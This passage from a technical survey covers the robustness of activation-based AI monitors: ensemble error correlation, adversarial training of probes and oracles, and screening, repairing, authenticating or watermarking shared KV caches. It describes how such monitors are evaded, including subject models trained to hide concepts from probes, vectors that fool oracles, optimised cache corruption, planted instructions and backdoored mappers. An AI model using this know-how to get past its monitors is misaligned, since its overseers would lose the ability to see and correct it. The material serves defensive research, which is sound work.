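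They also found that switching off the adapter in layers 18 to 23 of a failing oracle did the most to restore the probability of the hidden word. They used this only to locate the fault, but a partly disabled copy might serve as an extra reader that needs no further training. These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model and at most five secret words. The differences between oracles were also smaller on subject models that refused to give hints.

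Oracles are normally copies of the subject model. Building one on a different base model might offer the most independence, but it's hard because the oracle would first have to learn to translate the subject's activations.

Models that read text don't have this difficulty, but using models from different developers still adds less independence than people expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula for averaging correlated errors, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

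*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar errors, and suggests that even switching to a different kind of network may not make the errors varied enough. Mixing models from different families helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which mixing lowered the correlation between failures, but reliability improved by less than half of what independence would predict. The paper advises operators to measure *ρ* again whenever a model changes, and not to assume that models from different vendors are independent.

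All of this evidence comes from models answering questions, and some of those models are now old. It might not carry over to readers of activations, which also share a subject model. If that model's activations contain no representation of a danger, no set of readers can find it there.

### Whether a probe and an oracle fail together

Combining different kinds of readers is probably the easiest way to add variety. Bersia and Gaintseva's linear probes identified the hidden word with almost perfect accuracy from the same subject models that their oracles often failed on. The comparison favours the probes, because they only had to choose between five known words and "no secret". They also saw examples from every subject model in training, so they may have learned to recognise the models rather than the words. Still, a probe can catch what an oracle leaves out if the operator knows what to look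 for, and an oracle can answer questions that nobody trained a probe for.

A probe may also make different errors from a classifier that reads only text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found such a difference when they combined the two in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

Attacks don't always carry over from one kind of reader to another. The attacks on sparse features by Li, Srinivas and colleagues barely affected linear probes on the same activations. But in an informal experiment with two Gemma models fine-tuned to hide concepts from linear probes, an activation oracle also detected those concepts less reliably. The oracle's reliability fell less than the probes' did on the 9-billion-parameter model and more on the 27-billion-parameter one. Even without evasion, the oracle's false positive rate was above 25% for some concepts.

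The training in that experiment targeted only the probes, so the damage to the oracle was a side effect. An attacker who targeted both readers would presumably do better. The false positive rate is a more immediate problem. If the supervisor flags a request whenever any reader does, an oracle that flags a quarter of harmless requests makes the supervisor flag at least a quarter of them, however good the probe is.

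## Training readers on optimised activations

An ensemble leaves each reader's weaknesses in place and relies on the other readers to make up for them. An operator can also try to remove the weaknesses through *adversarial training*, which means finding activations that fool a reader and training it to judge them correctly. Athalye and his colleagues retested nine image defences, and the two that didn't depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training.

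### Two nested steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses. For a reader *g* with weights *θ*, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(h,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *y* is the correct verdict on the activation *h*, and the loss *L* is a number that grows as the reader's verdict gets worse. The disturbance *δ* can point in any direction but can't be longer than *ε*. Training alternates between two steps:

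1. Keep the reader's weights fixed and search for the *δ* that raises the loss most. The search usually starts from a random *δ*, follows the gradient for a few steps, and shortens *δ* whenever it gets longer than *ε*.
2. Give the reader *h* + *δ* with the original label *y*, and adjust its weights to lower the loss.

Every adjustment to the reader changes which disturbances work best, so the search has to start again for each batch of examples. With ten search steps per example, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. This increase matters little for a linear probe but a lot for an activation oracle with a million training examples.

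If the worst-case loss on *h* is low enough, no disturbance of length *ε* or less can change the verdict on *h*. This guarantee doesn't cover longer disturbances, and it holds only if the search finds the worst one within that length. Mądry and colleagues tested the search by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so a single search probably gets near the worst disturbance that an attacker using gradients could find. Their classifier for small colour images labelled only 46% of attacked images correctly, but that is a good result for this field, and it held up in the later retest.

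Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on optimised disturbances. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a digit classifier on optimised disturbances, and its error rate on attacked digits dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. When the adversarially trained classifier made a mistake, its average confidence was 81.4%, so a supervisor couldn't use low confidence to spot the remaining failures.

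### What it does to a linear probe

For a linear probe, the first step needs no search. Let *y* be +1 for harmful activations and −1 for harmless ones, and let *b* include the alarm threshold, so that a positive score raises an alarm. The *margin* is *m* = *y*(*w·h* + *b*), which is positive when the verdict is correct. A disturbance changes it to

$$y\big(w\cdot(h+\delta)+b\big) = m + y\,(w\cdot\delta)$$

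The product *w·δ* is largest in size when *δ* is parallel to *w*, where it equals |*w*||*δ*|. The worst disturbance therefore has the full length *ε* and points along *w* in whichever direction lowers the margin:

$$\delta^{*} = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{|w|}, \qquad m_{\text{worst}} = m - \varepsilon\,|w|$$

If |*w*| is 1 and the margin is 3, the worst disturbance with *ε* = 2 leaves a margin of 1, and the verdict stays the same. With *ε* = 4 the margin is −1 and the verdict flips. Doubling all the weights and *b* doesn't help, because the margin becomes 6 but the worst disturbance with *ε* = 4 now reduces it by 8. Robustness depends on *m*/|*w*|, the distance from the activation to the probe's decision boundary.

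Adversarial training thus requires a larger margin relative to the weights, and linear classifiers can also get one in other ways. For data that a flat boundary can separate, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) revisits a proof that the linear classifier that withstands the largest *ε* is the one whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training example. It also shows that ordinary gradient descent approaches this classifier on its own if it runs for long enough. For classes that overlap, *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) proves that a common penalty on large weights is equivalent to preparing for disturbances of the same maximum size in every direction.

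Training a probe with a weight penalty already does much of what adversarial training would do. The protection is incomplete, since the probe in *Latent Undertow* had a weight penalty and typing errors still lowered its detection rate.

Training also cannot prevent every error. If a harmful activation and a harmless one are 6 apart, a disturbance of length 3 can move either of them to the midpoint. Any reader's verdict there, including an oracle's, is wrong for one of the two.

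Below that limit, an oracle or another non-linear reader can gain more from this training than a linear reader can. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can keep its output constant around each training example and still give different examples different outputs. Mądry and colleagues found that a network must be much larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

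### How large a disturbance to train on

Image researchers choose an *ε* so small that a person can hardly see the change, which ensures that the correct label stays the same. Nobody can make that judgement by looking at an activation. Most attackers also can't add a chosen *δ* to *h*. They change the text or the model's weights, and the subject model determines how far *h* moves.

*Latent Undertow* measured some of these movements. Typing errors rotated the activation vector but hardly changed its length |*h*|. Rotating the vector by an angle *α* moves its tip by 2|*h*| sin(*α*/2), and the table uses this formula to convert the measured angles into distances.

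| Change to the text | Where the activation was read | Turn | Distance moved, as a share of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mistyped letter | At the mistyped word | 43° to 56° | 0.73 to 0.94 |
| One mistyped letter | At the end of the message, ten tokens later | 4.7° | 0.08 |
| Final question mark replaced by a slash | At the end of the message | 26.4° | 0.46 |
| A different prompt altogether | At the end of the message | 34.6° | 0.59 |

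An *ε* of 0.1|*h*| would cover the second row but not the third. An *ε* of 0.46|*h*| would cover both, but it would also be large enough to move two activations 0.59|*h*| apart to their midpoint. If a harmful and a harmless prompt were that close, no reader could pass the training test on both. The prompts behind the last row were all ordinary instructions, so harmful prompts may well lie farther from harmless ones. In short messages, even one error can move the activation farther than these distances. Misspelling "France" as "Crance" in a one-line question turned the final activation by 44.2°, though the model still answered "Paris".

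If *ε* is too large, the reader becomes useless. Faghri and colleagues show that as *ε* grows, the best the classifier can do is give every input the most common label. A supervisor trained mostly on harmless requests would then never raise an alarm.

Length is also a crude way to decide which disturbances matter, since even a long *δ* doesn't change a linear probe's output if it is at right angles to *w*. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that real inputs can't produce every possible activation. A ball of radius *ε* around *h* probably contains many activations that no text could cause, and it leaves out some that a single typo does cause. An operator could instead train the reader on shifts collected from real changes, such as rewordings, typos and harmless fine-tuning.

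Activation oracles receive only the direction of *h*, so a disturbance is better measured by how far it turns *h* than by its length. A disturbance of length 0.1|*h*| can turn an activation by at most 5.7°. An attacker who retrains the subject model can change activations by any length or angle that keeps the harmful behaviour working.

### Training the subject model instead

*Latent adversarial training* also searches for harmful disturbances to activations, but it uses them to train the subject model. The early layers compute *h*, the search adds *δ*, and the later layers must still produce the right output. The formula is almost the same as for training a reader, with the later layers in place of *g*, so the two methods are easy to confuse. A supervisor's operator would keep the subject model fixed and train only the reader.

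Casper and colleagues use disturbances as stand-ins for inputs nobody has thought to test, such as new jailbreaks and unknown backdoor triggers. They say they are not defending against an attacker with access to activations. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses a similar search to make a model's answers less sensitive to how the user phrases a question.

One of Casper and colleagues' experiments comes close to training a reader. They trained a 24-layer classifier to decide whether a text describes someone getting injured, and disturbed its activations at the third layer, so the remaining 21 layers had to classify disturbed activations, much as a reader would. They scored each method on both ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks written by people. Disturbing the third layer improved this combined score by only 1.1% more than disturbing the word embeddings (the vectors that enter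 the first layer). In a similar comparison on images, the difference was 68%. Under some settings, training on disturbed activations even made a backdoored language model more responsive to its trigger.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for disturbances to a model's activations that would produce a particular harmful answer. They disturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and chose the limit by trying several values. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the most successful attack worked 48.8% of the time at first, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after training with disturbances to the embeddings and the four layers. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand.

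Some developers train on random disturbances instead of searching for the worst ones. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds them to selected layers during 20 training steps, then blends the trained model with the original. This needs far less computation, but by the linear formula, a random disturbance in 4,096 dimensions typically changes a margin about 1/64 as much as the worst one of the same length. Casper and colleagues trained on random disturbances as a control, and this usually did worse than training with the search.

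Training a subject model to resist jailbreaks can leave less for the supervisor to catch, but it also changes the model's activations, so the operator has to retest the readers and perhaps retrain them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when hidden layers were disturbed during training, some networks learned to make the activations there very large, so that a disturbance of fixed size mattered less. If a subject model did the same, a linear probe that reads the raw activations and keeps its old threshold could become badly miscalibrated.

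A more promising way to help a reader is to train the subject model so that real attacks move *h* less. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) pairs each plain request with an adversarially reworded version. Training penalises the squared distance between the activations of the model being trained on the reworded request and the original model's activations on the plain one, at every layer and at the closing tokens that both prompts share. If this works, a probe that recognises the plain request should recognise the reworded one too. The method is meant to make the subject model behave consistently, so its benefit to probes needs a separate test.

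### Retraining a probe on typing errors

An operator can also alter the text, compute the activations it produces, and train the reader on those. This restricts training to activations that a text-only attacker could cause. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, similarly found that training language models on altered input made them more robust than training them on disturbed embeddings, which mainly improved performance on new ordinary data.

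*Latent Undertow* tested a linear probe on the last token of the user's message in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe had to separate ordinary requests from malicious ones, including jailbreaks and planted instructions, across 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. The test added an average of 3.3 typing errors to each prompt. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while the AUC only fell from 0.998 to 0.993. The detection rate of a small neural network reading the same token fell by 12.5 points, so the more powerful reader was no more robust to typing errors.

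The researchers then retrained the probe on random mixtures of errors. Each training prompt had a 50% chance of getting each of four kinds of error, and every prompt got at least one. Detection on the full set of errors rose to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the drop the errors had caused. When the researchers tested one kind of error at a time, detection ranged from 93.8% to 98.0%. Detection on clean text stayed at about 97.5%.

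This is good evidence that a probe can learn to tolerate familiar variation. It is much weaker evidence that it can resist attackers, because nobody chose the errors to fool this probe, and the retrained probe was trained and tested on nearly the same kinds of error. The paper points out that an attacker could use the same errors deliberately, but an attacker could also try any other change to the text.

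The operator could bring this training closer to the nested objective with moderate extra compute. Four kinds of error give 15 possible combinations, ignoring which letters and punctuation marks are used. For each training prompt, the operator could compute the activations for all 15 and train on whichever one the current probe performs worst on. The subject model would have to process each prompt 15 times, but the operator could store the activations and reuse them as the probe changed.

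A larger problem is that training on small changes to familiar attacks doesn't prepare a probe for an attack from an unfamiliar source. When the researchers in the same study trained the original linear probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out, its average AUC was 0.81, before they added any errors. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts, it caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

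### Attacking again after retraining

Refitting a probe on evasions can restore detection of them, but the operator has to catch them first. The attacker can also attack the refitted probe. Casper and colleagues cite earlier work in which language classifiers trained on examples from one attack method remained somewhat vulnerable to that method. A fair test therefore includes another attack on the reader after its last round of training.

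Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, ran such tests on small models. The monitors read activations through a linear map, which converts each layer's activation into scores for the words it is pushing the subject model towards. The simpler monitors count how many of the top words concern safety and raise an alarm if the count is high enough. A learned monitor instead applies logistic regression to the counts of safety words and harm words from every layer. Mosafer set the thresholds to allow 5% false alarms and compared the monitors on three models with between 135 million and 1.5 billion parameters, using 15 harmful requests for each model.

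Automated attacks could avoid triggering the simpler monitors without becoming less successful. An attack aimed at the learned monitor succeeded for only one of the 15 requests with one model, and for none with the other two. Mosafer concludes that the learned monitor was the only one that an adaptive attack could not evade without becoming less successful.

The detailed results give this conclusion little support. The learned monitor did not raise an alarm on any attacked prompt, so the attacks failed because they lost their effect on the subject model. That effect was small to begin with, since attacks aimed at other targets in the same comparison succeeded on at most two of the 15 requests, and on none for the smallest model. The learned monitor flagged 0%, 13% and 53% of plainly worded harmful requests on the three models. It never raised an alarm on the smallest model, whether or not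 the request was harmful, so the result there provides no evidence about its resistance to attack.

Success rates were much higher in Mosafer's main attack runs, at 40% to 84% with 50 requests per model. But an attack counted as successful if the answer opened by agreeing to the request. A language model that judged a sample of the full answers rated between 0% and 13% harmful, and a stricter judge rated up to 47% of some sets harmful.

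Mosafer also retrained the smallest subject model to keep the safety reading from disappearing on attacked prompts. Training ran for three rounds, with new attacks on the current model between rounds to get fresh examples. The retrained model still failed when attacked again. The attack designed to silence the monitor had succeeded on 4 of 15 requests before retraining. Afterwards it succeeded on between 4 and 8, depending on how heavily training weighted the new goal, and the monitor raised no alarms at any weighting.

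The retraining may have failed partly because it barely changed the quantity it targeted, which moved only from 0.17 to 0.15. Readings on harmless prompts rose, however, which pushed the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate from 1.27 to 4.78. One method failed on one very small model, which isn't enough evidence to conclude that repeated attack and retraining is hopeless.

*Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks*, a workshop paper, reports that probes on a network's layers were significantly more robust than the network itself. Some probes were trained on attacked examples and others only on ordinary training data, so the comparison with the network does not show how much the attacked examples helped.

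### Optimised vectors and activation oracles

A literature search found no activation oracle trained on optimised activations. The tasks Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on made it work in settings unlike its training data, but those settings did not include vectors designed to mislead it.

The best reason to try such training comes from *Dreaming Vectors*, an informal study of an oracle for Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The study used gradients to search for vectors that made the oracle report a chosen concept with over 99% probability. It then added each vector to the subject model's activations to see whether it affected the model's answers.

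With one vector that the oracle read as "bird", the subject model listed five birds when asked to name five animals. The author then searched for a second vector that would produce the same reading while changing the subject model as little as possible. The oracle read this one as "bird" with equal confidence, but the model named a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. On neutral prompts, the first vector changed the model's final-layer activations by a mean squared difference of 52, and the second by only 1.5. At more than three times its original strength, the second vector made the model incoherent, but the model still didn't mention birds.

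The post presents this as limited evidence. The bird result held up in three attempts, but "bird" was the only concept for which the method worked reliably. The project took about 20 hours, covered one model, and read activations from only one layer. Because the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model, the vector may have acted directly on the oracle, pushing it towards saying "bird" much as steering would. The post calls this unlikely but doesn't test it. It describes the finding as "sort of useless for now" because current oracles invent so many answers without any attack.

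One proposal is to use reinforcement learning to train an oracle to resist vectors optimised to mislead it. An operator would search for a vector that the oracle reads as a concept, then test whether the vector has the expected effect on the subject model. If it doesn't, the operator would reward the oracle for rejecting the reading. The operator would then repeat the search on the improved oracle.

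The hardest part would be deciding what the oracle should answer. An image attack changes a picture of a cat too little to make it a picture of a dog, so the correct label stays the same, but adding a vector to an activation can actually add the concept of a bird. The first bird vector seems to have done this, and training the oracle to reject it would make the oracle worse. Steering the model with a vector helps to show whether the vector added the concept or only fooled the oracle, but it isn't conclusive, because an activation can hold information that the model doesn't use in its next answer.

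There may also be far too many misleading vectors to cover in training. The author compared vectors found through the oracle with standard steering vectors for the same concepts, and their cosine similarity was mostly below 0.05. The oracle read the concept from both kinds, so quite different directions can produce the same reading. Training against a few of them might leave most of the others still able to mislead the oracle. The loss also depends on the question, and a disturbance that doesn't change the answer to one question may reverse the answer to another.

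Such training could damage the oracle in other ways. If "No" were the correct answer for every optimised vector, the oracle might learn to say "No" more often, and Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles already say it too readily. The training set would therefore also need disturbed activations in which the concept is present. The oracle might also learn to recognise vectors that come from a search without getting better at reading them, just as some probes learn to detect fine-tuning.

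Bersia and Gaintseva found blind spots in their retrained oracles. An oracle trained to reject false bird vectors could likewise stop reporting real birds, so the operator would need to test it on ordinary activations for each concept used in the training, as well as on new attacks.

For a model that continues from another model's cache, training would have to add the disturbances to the stored keys and values. Hardening the model against hostile text may not be enough, since the protection that Baser and colleagues tested largely failed to carry over to caches.

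## Screening, repairing and authenticating activations before they are read

Adversarial training changes the reader. An operator can also leave the reader unchanged and, when activations arrive, reject or correct those that look wrong, or verify who sent them. Most of the evidence on this comes from cache readers rather than supervisors.

### Why anyone would accept another model's cache

In Brito and Baquero's system of specialists and a coordinator, a planner first lists what evidence a question needs. Each specialist then receives the shared facts plus some that only it has. A verifier can exclude a specialist after reading its visible statement, but can't inspect the cache.

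In the main test, every role used Qwen3-4B. The coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions exactly right (33.8%) when it received caches and 15 (23.1%) when it received only statements, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.14). The gap was clearer with Qwen3-8B (41.5% against 26.2%, p = 0.03). On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, Qwen3-4B scored 45.0% with caches and 24.4% with text. The gain is probably real, so operators have a reason to accept caches despite the risk.

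Brito and Baquero then let an attacker control one specialist per question. The attacker either made the specialist argue for a wrong answer or altered a few entries at the end of its cache, leaving the entries for its evidence intact. Without an attack, the coordinator scored 32.3% in these runs.

| What the attacker did | No defence | Auditing the statements | Checking magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
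| Argued for a chosen wrong answer | 23.1% | 20.0% | Not tested |
| Replaced entries with random numbers | 0% | 15.4% | 33.8% |
| Multiplied entries by eight | 0% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Optimised entries, keeping their magnitude normal | 7.7% | Not reported | 7.7% |

### Screening by statement, magnitude or trained detector

Auditing the statements can't reveal an altered cache, because the attacker can leave the statement untouched. The audit also did badly against specialists that made false claims. The verifier excluded 33 of the 65 lying specialists (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest ones (47%), so it barely distinguished between them. The partial recovery in the table probably comes from the verifier excluding so many specialists that the corrupted one is sometimes among them.

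The magnitude check computes the ratio of the size of each specialist's keys to the median for the other specialists. It rejects at most one specialist, and only if that specialist's ratio is above 1.25. The check caught both kinds of crude corruption on all 65 questions and rejected none of the 253 honest caches. On HotPotQA, it caught all 7,405 corrupted specialists under each attack. However, Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after seeing the data, and the limit of one rejection assumes that the attacker controls only one specialist. With two corrupted specialists, a limit of one lets many attacks through, while a limit of two discards about half of the divided evidence.

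An attacker can avoid this check by keeping the magnitude normal, though that alone does little damage. Random changes of normal size left accuracy at 35.4%, so the size of crude corruption caused much of its harm. But when the attacker used gradients to choose the changes, accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.7%, or from 21 correct answers to 5, and the check rejected nothing. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the same kind of attack cut accuracy from 47.0% to 16.0%, again with no rejections.

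The magnitude check still makes an attack harder for someone without gradients. Changes optimised on a neighbouring question reduced accuracy only to 24.6%, and one fixed change applied to every question did no harm. In these tests, the attacker could do serious damage undetected only by optimising separately for each question.

Brito and Baquero also tried a *learned sanitiser*, a trained detector that scores how abnormal each specialist's cache is and drops the most abnormal one. The sanitiser raised accuracy from 12.3% to 16.9% against a gradient attack that ignored it. When the attacker also optimised against it, the sanitiser rejected none of the 65 corrupted specialists, and accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 10.8% for dropping the same number of specialists at random. That difference is a single question, so the sanitiser did no better than chance.

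One difficulty is that an honest specialist can look unusual because it has evidence that nobody else has. Supervisors have the same problem because a subject model with a hidden plan may well have unusual activations, which the supervisor needs to read rather than discard.

### Authenticating the sender

Cryptographic authentication doesn't require knowing what a normal cache looks like. Brito and Baquero used an HMAC, a standard code for authenticating messages that works like a signature, except that the sender and receiver share one secret key. An HMAC relies on a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short digest. Changing a single number in a 279 MB cache gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find another cache with the same digest.

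1. The sender computes one digest of its cache and another of its visible statement.
2. It writes a list, called a manifest, with its own identity, the session, the model, both digests, and metadata about the cache.
3. It combines the manifest with the secret key *k* to compute a tag *t*:

$$t = \text{HMAC}_k\big(\text{sender},\ \text{session},\ \text{model},\ \text{hash(statement)},\ \text{metadata},\ \text{hash(cache)}\big)$$

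4. The receiver computes both digests again from what actually arrived, and compares them with the manifest.
5. It computes the tag again with its own copy of *k* and rejects the cache if anything differs.

If an attacker alters the cache in transit, its digest no longer matches the manifest. Changing the manifest to match doesn't help, because the attacker can't compute the new tag without *k*. The session entry stops the attacker from reusing a genuine cache from an earlier question, and the statement's digest stops them from attaching a genuine cache to a different statement.

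The system accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. This test replayed earlier runs that had not stored the full caches, so it compared recorded identities and metadata rather than the actual numbers. In separate tests on real caches, the system rejected a change to a single value, a wrong session and a wrong key. Since the security comes from the cryptography, these counts mainly show that the code works.

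The receiver also needs a rule for what to do after it rejects a cache. On the 65 questions, dropping the specialist gave 33.8% accuracy, while falling back on its statement gave 18.5%. On the 100 HotPotQA questions, the two rules were nearly equal, at 45.0% and 46.0%. Dropping the specialist did not lower accuracy on the 65 questions, presumably because the coordinator seldom needed it. In another test, though, 10 of 21 correct answers had at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong. An attacker who only wants to suppress evidence can therefore succeed by getting a cache rejected.

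An HMAC doesn't protect against a compromised sender. The sender computes its digests from whatever cache it holds, so a malicious cache gets a matching manifest and a valid tag. In all four attacks in the table, the attacker controlled the specialist, so their caches would have passed the HMAC check. The cache of an honest specialist that had read a hostile web page would also pass, as would the activations of a subject model that had learned to evade a probe.

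The HMAC therefore protects only against someone who can alter activations between the sender and the receiver but doesn't have the key. Such tampering is mainly a concern when caches move between machines or vendors.

An operator who has the text and the subject model's weights can do a stronger check by recomputing the activations and comparing them with those received, which would expose a sender that had altered them. Recomputing uses the computation that sharing was meant to save, but the operator could limit it to a random sample of requests. The comparison would have to allow for small differences, because a model doesn't compute exactly the same numbers every time. Baser and colleagues found that changing the batch size changed 47% of one set of answers, but only 2.1% of the verdicts on whether those answers were harmful. Recomputing wouldn't help against hostile text or a subject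 model trained to evade, because the activations would come out the same.

### When a cache comes from a different model

Baser and colleagues studied caches passed between different models. A *source* model processes the text, and a trained translator called a *mapper* converts the source model's cache for the *target* model, which processes only the last token of the prompt before it starts to answer.

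The test of planted instructions used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data, as the target and an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama as the source. The researchers planted an instruction in 208 tasks, in eight variants. The target followed 0.4% of the planted instructions when it read the text itself, between 26% and 30% through the four mappers with the default training data, and 44.2% through another mapper. The lowest figure through any mapper was 1.9%, but the target often refused the whole request in that case. An undefended version of the target followed 34.7% when it read the text itself.

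Translation errors don't explain most of this. When the undefended version of the target computed the cache, which needs no translation, the hardened target still followed 31.9% of the planted instructions. The hardening seems to work mostly while the model processes the untrusted text, and a model that receives a finished cache skips that step. A monitor that reused the subject model's cache to save time could lose its protection in the same way. The safest remedy would be for the monitor to reprocess the text itself.

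### Repairing the cache

Most of the repair tests used a different attack, in which the source was a model with its safety training removed. They measured the share of harmful requests the target then answered. Adding examples of refusals to the mapper's training data cut that share from 51.6% to about 32% on one pair of models, but the target answered only 20.5% when it read the requests itself. With VReparo, an existing method that pulls the cached values towards those the target would have computed, the target in the Qwen pair still answered between 26.7% and 56.2%, compared with 18.8% normally. Neither method was trained against an attacker.

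Their own repair, HandoffGuard, adds a learned correction to every token's key *k* and value *v* in each layer:

$$\begin{bmatrix} k \\ v \end{bmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{bmatrix} k \\ v \end{bmatrix} + r\,U\,\text{GELU}\left(D \begin{bmatrix} k/|k| \\ v/|v| \end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The matrix *D* compresses the rescaled key and value to 64 numbers, and the smooth function GELU makes the correction non-linear. The matrix *U* expands the result back to full size, and *r* scales it to the token's typical magnitude. This low-rank correction can move the cache along at most 64 directions in each layer. *U* starts at zero, so the guard leaves the cache unchanged before training.

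To train the guard, the researchers recorded how the target replied when it read each prompt itself. They then adjusted *D* and *U* until the target produced nearly the same first 32 tokens from the received cache, so harmless prompts should keep their normal answers. They trained the standard guard on caches from both the normal source and the tampered one. Training for a stronger version also included optimised disturbances to the source's input, similar to adversarial training of a reader. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each target answered.

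| Target | Reading the text itself | Cache from tampered source | With standard guard | With stronger guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

The guard for the Ministral pair has about 10 million parameters, while the pair's mapper has about a billion. On long prompts it takes 3.6% to 8.2% of the time the target would need to process the text itself. The standard version lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 1.8 points and hardly changed how often the target refused safe prompts. The stronger version made the Llama target refuse 14.0% of safe prompts, up from 6.8%, and 87.4% of harmless role-play requests.

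These tests used the same tampered sources that the guard had trained on, so they don't show how it handles unfamiliar ones. The guard also transferred unevenly to other mappers. With a different mapper on the Qwen pair, the stronger guard cut the rate only from 55.0% to 33.8%, though retraining it for that mapper lowered the rate to 19.6%.

The guards also reduced how often the hardened Llama followed planted instructions, from 29.6% to 10.0% with the standard version and to zero with the stronger one. They did this by making it refuse inputs. With the stronger guard, it refused 94% of inputs that contained a planted instruction and 18% of clean ones. A supervisor could treat these refusals as alarms, but the false positive rate would be far too high for most services.

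An attacker who knew the guard's weights could still get past it. When Baser and colleagues retrained the tampered source against the stronger guard, the targets answered between 73.3% and 87.5% of harmful requests. Without access to the guard, the rates after the same retraining were 12.1% on Qwen and 9.2% on Llama, so the protection depends on keeping the weights secret. A probe for refusal in the target's own activations still gave normal readings during the successful attack, so a supervisor that relied on it would have missed the attack.

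The operator has to be able to trust the mapper too. Baser and colleagues showed that someone who supplies part of the mapper's training data can plant a backdoor that weakens the target's refusals when a trigger appears. In one case, the backdoored mapper looked safer than the clean one when the trigger was absent, because the target answered 13% to 14% of harmful requests instead of 22%.

### Watermarks inside the cache

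An HMAC tag travels alongside the cache. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead hides a faint pattern in the cache's own numbers, meant as a *fragile watermark* that harmful tampering would destroy. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each attention head's key and value vectors and assigns each a random-looking sign *σ* of +1 or −1. The sender adds *ασ* to each selected number, where *α* is small.

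A receiver with the key multiplies the numbers by the same signs and averages them over the *n* heads. If *vᵢ* is the original number in head *i*, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,(v_i + \alpha\,\sigma_i) = \alpha + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,v_i$$

because *σᵢ*² is always 1. The last term tends towards zero, since the signs have nothing to do with the original numbers, and the watermark remains. The receiver converts this into a correlation, averages it over all layers, and accepts the cache if the score is above 0.01.

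The watermark is good at showing who produced a cache. In 1,500 handoffs between Qwen3-4B agents, genuine caches scored at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. Accuracy on four benchmarks changed by no more than sampling error. Caches reused for a new question always passed when the key was fixed, but only 1 in 500 passed when the key also depended on the question.

The evidence that the watermark detects tampering is much weaker than the reported figure of 100% suggests. In one test, changes to the cache cut the system's accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4%, but the average watermark score fell only from 0.307 to 0.302. Beheshti and Xu count this as a success because the watermark was still detectable. But under their own rule, the receiver accepts a cache if its watermark is detectable. Every tampering attack in their main results left the average score above the acceptance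 threshold.

A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because harmlessly rounding the cache to 8 bits lowered the score further, to 0.296. Comparing layers revealed which ones an attacker had altered, but that test used an untouched copy of each cache, which a receiver wouldn't have. The researchers also tried to erase or overwrite the watermark, but an attacker who wants the cache accepted has no reason to remove it.

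The watermark can catch a compromised agent that replaces its input with its own content. Each agent in the system adds to the cache it receives, so the first agent's watermark should still be present at the end. When an agent in the middle replaced its input, the first agent's watermark was missing in at least 495 of 500 cases. An agent that keeps its input and adds harmful content under its own valid watermark goes undetected.

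Tagging each agent's part of the cache with an HMAC should catch the same substitution, since later agents don't alter earlier entries. The watermark's main advantage is that it survives rounding, which would invalidate an HMAC. The watermark is currently slow, taking about 0.22 seconds to embed and 0.15 to check for 14 tokens. Both times grow in proportion to length, so 1,000 tokens would take about 16 seconds to embed and 11 to check, though faster code should help a lot.

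### How much carries over to activation oracles

The usual oracle insertion step discards an activation's length, so the multiplication by eight that reduced the coordinator to 0% would have no effect. With the default strength, the oracle's activation at a placeholder can at most double in length:

$$|r'| \le |r| + |r| = 2|r|$$

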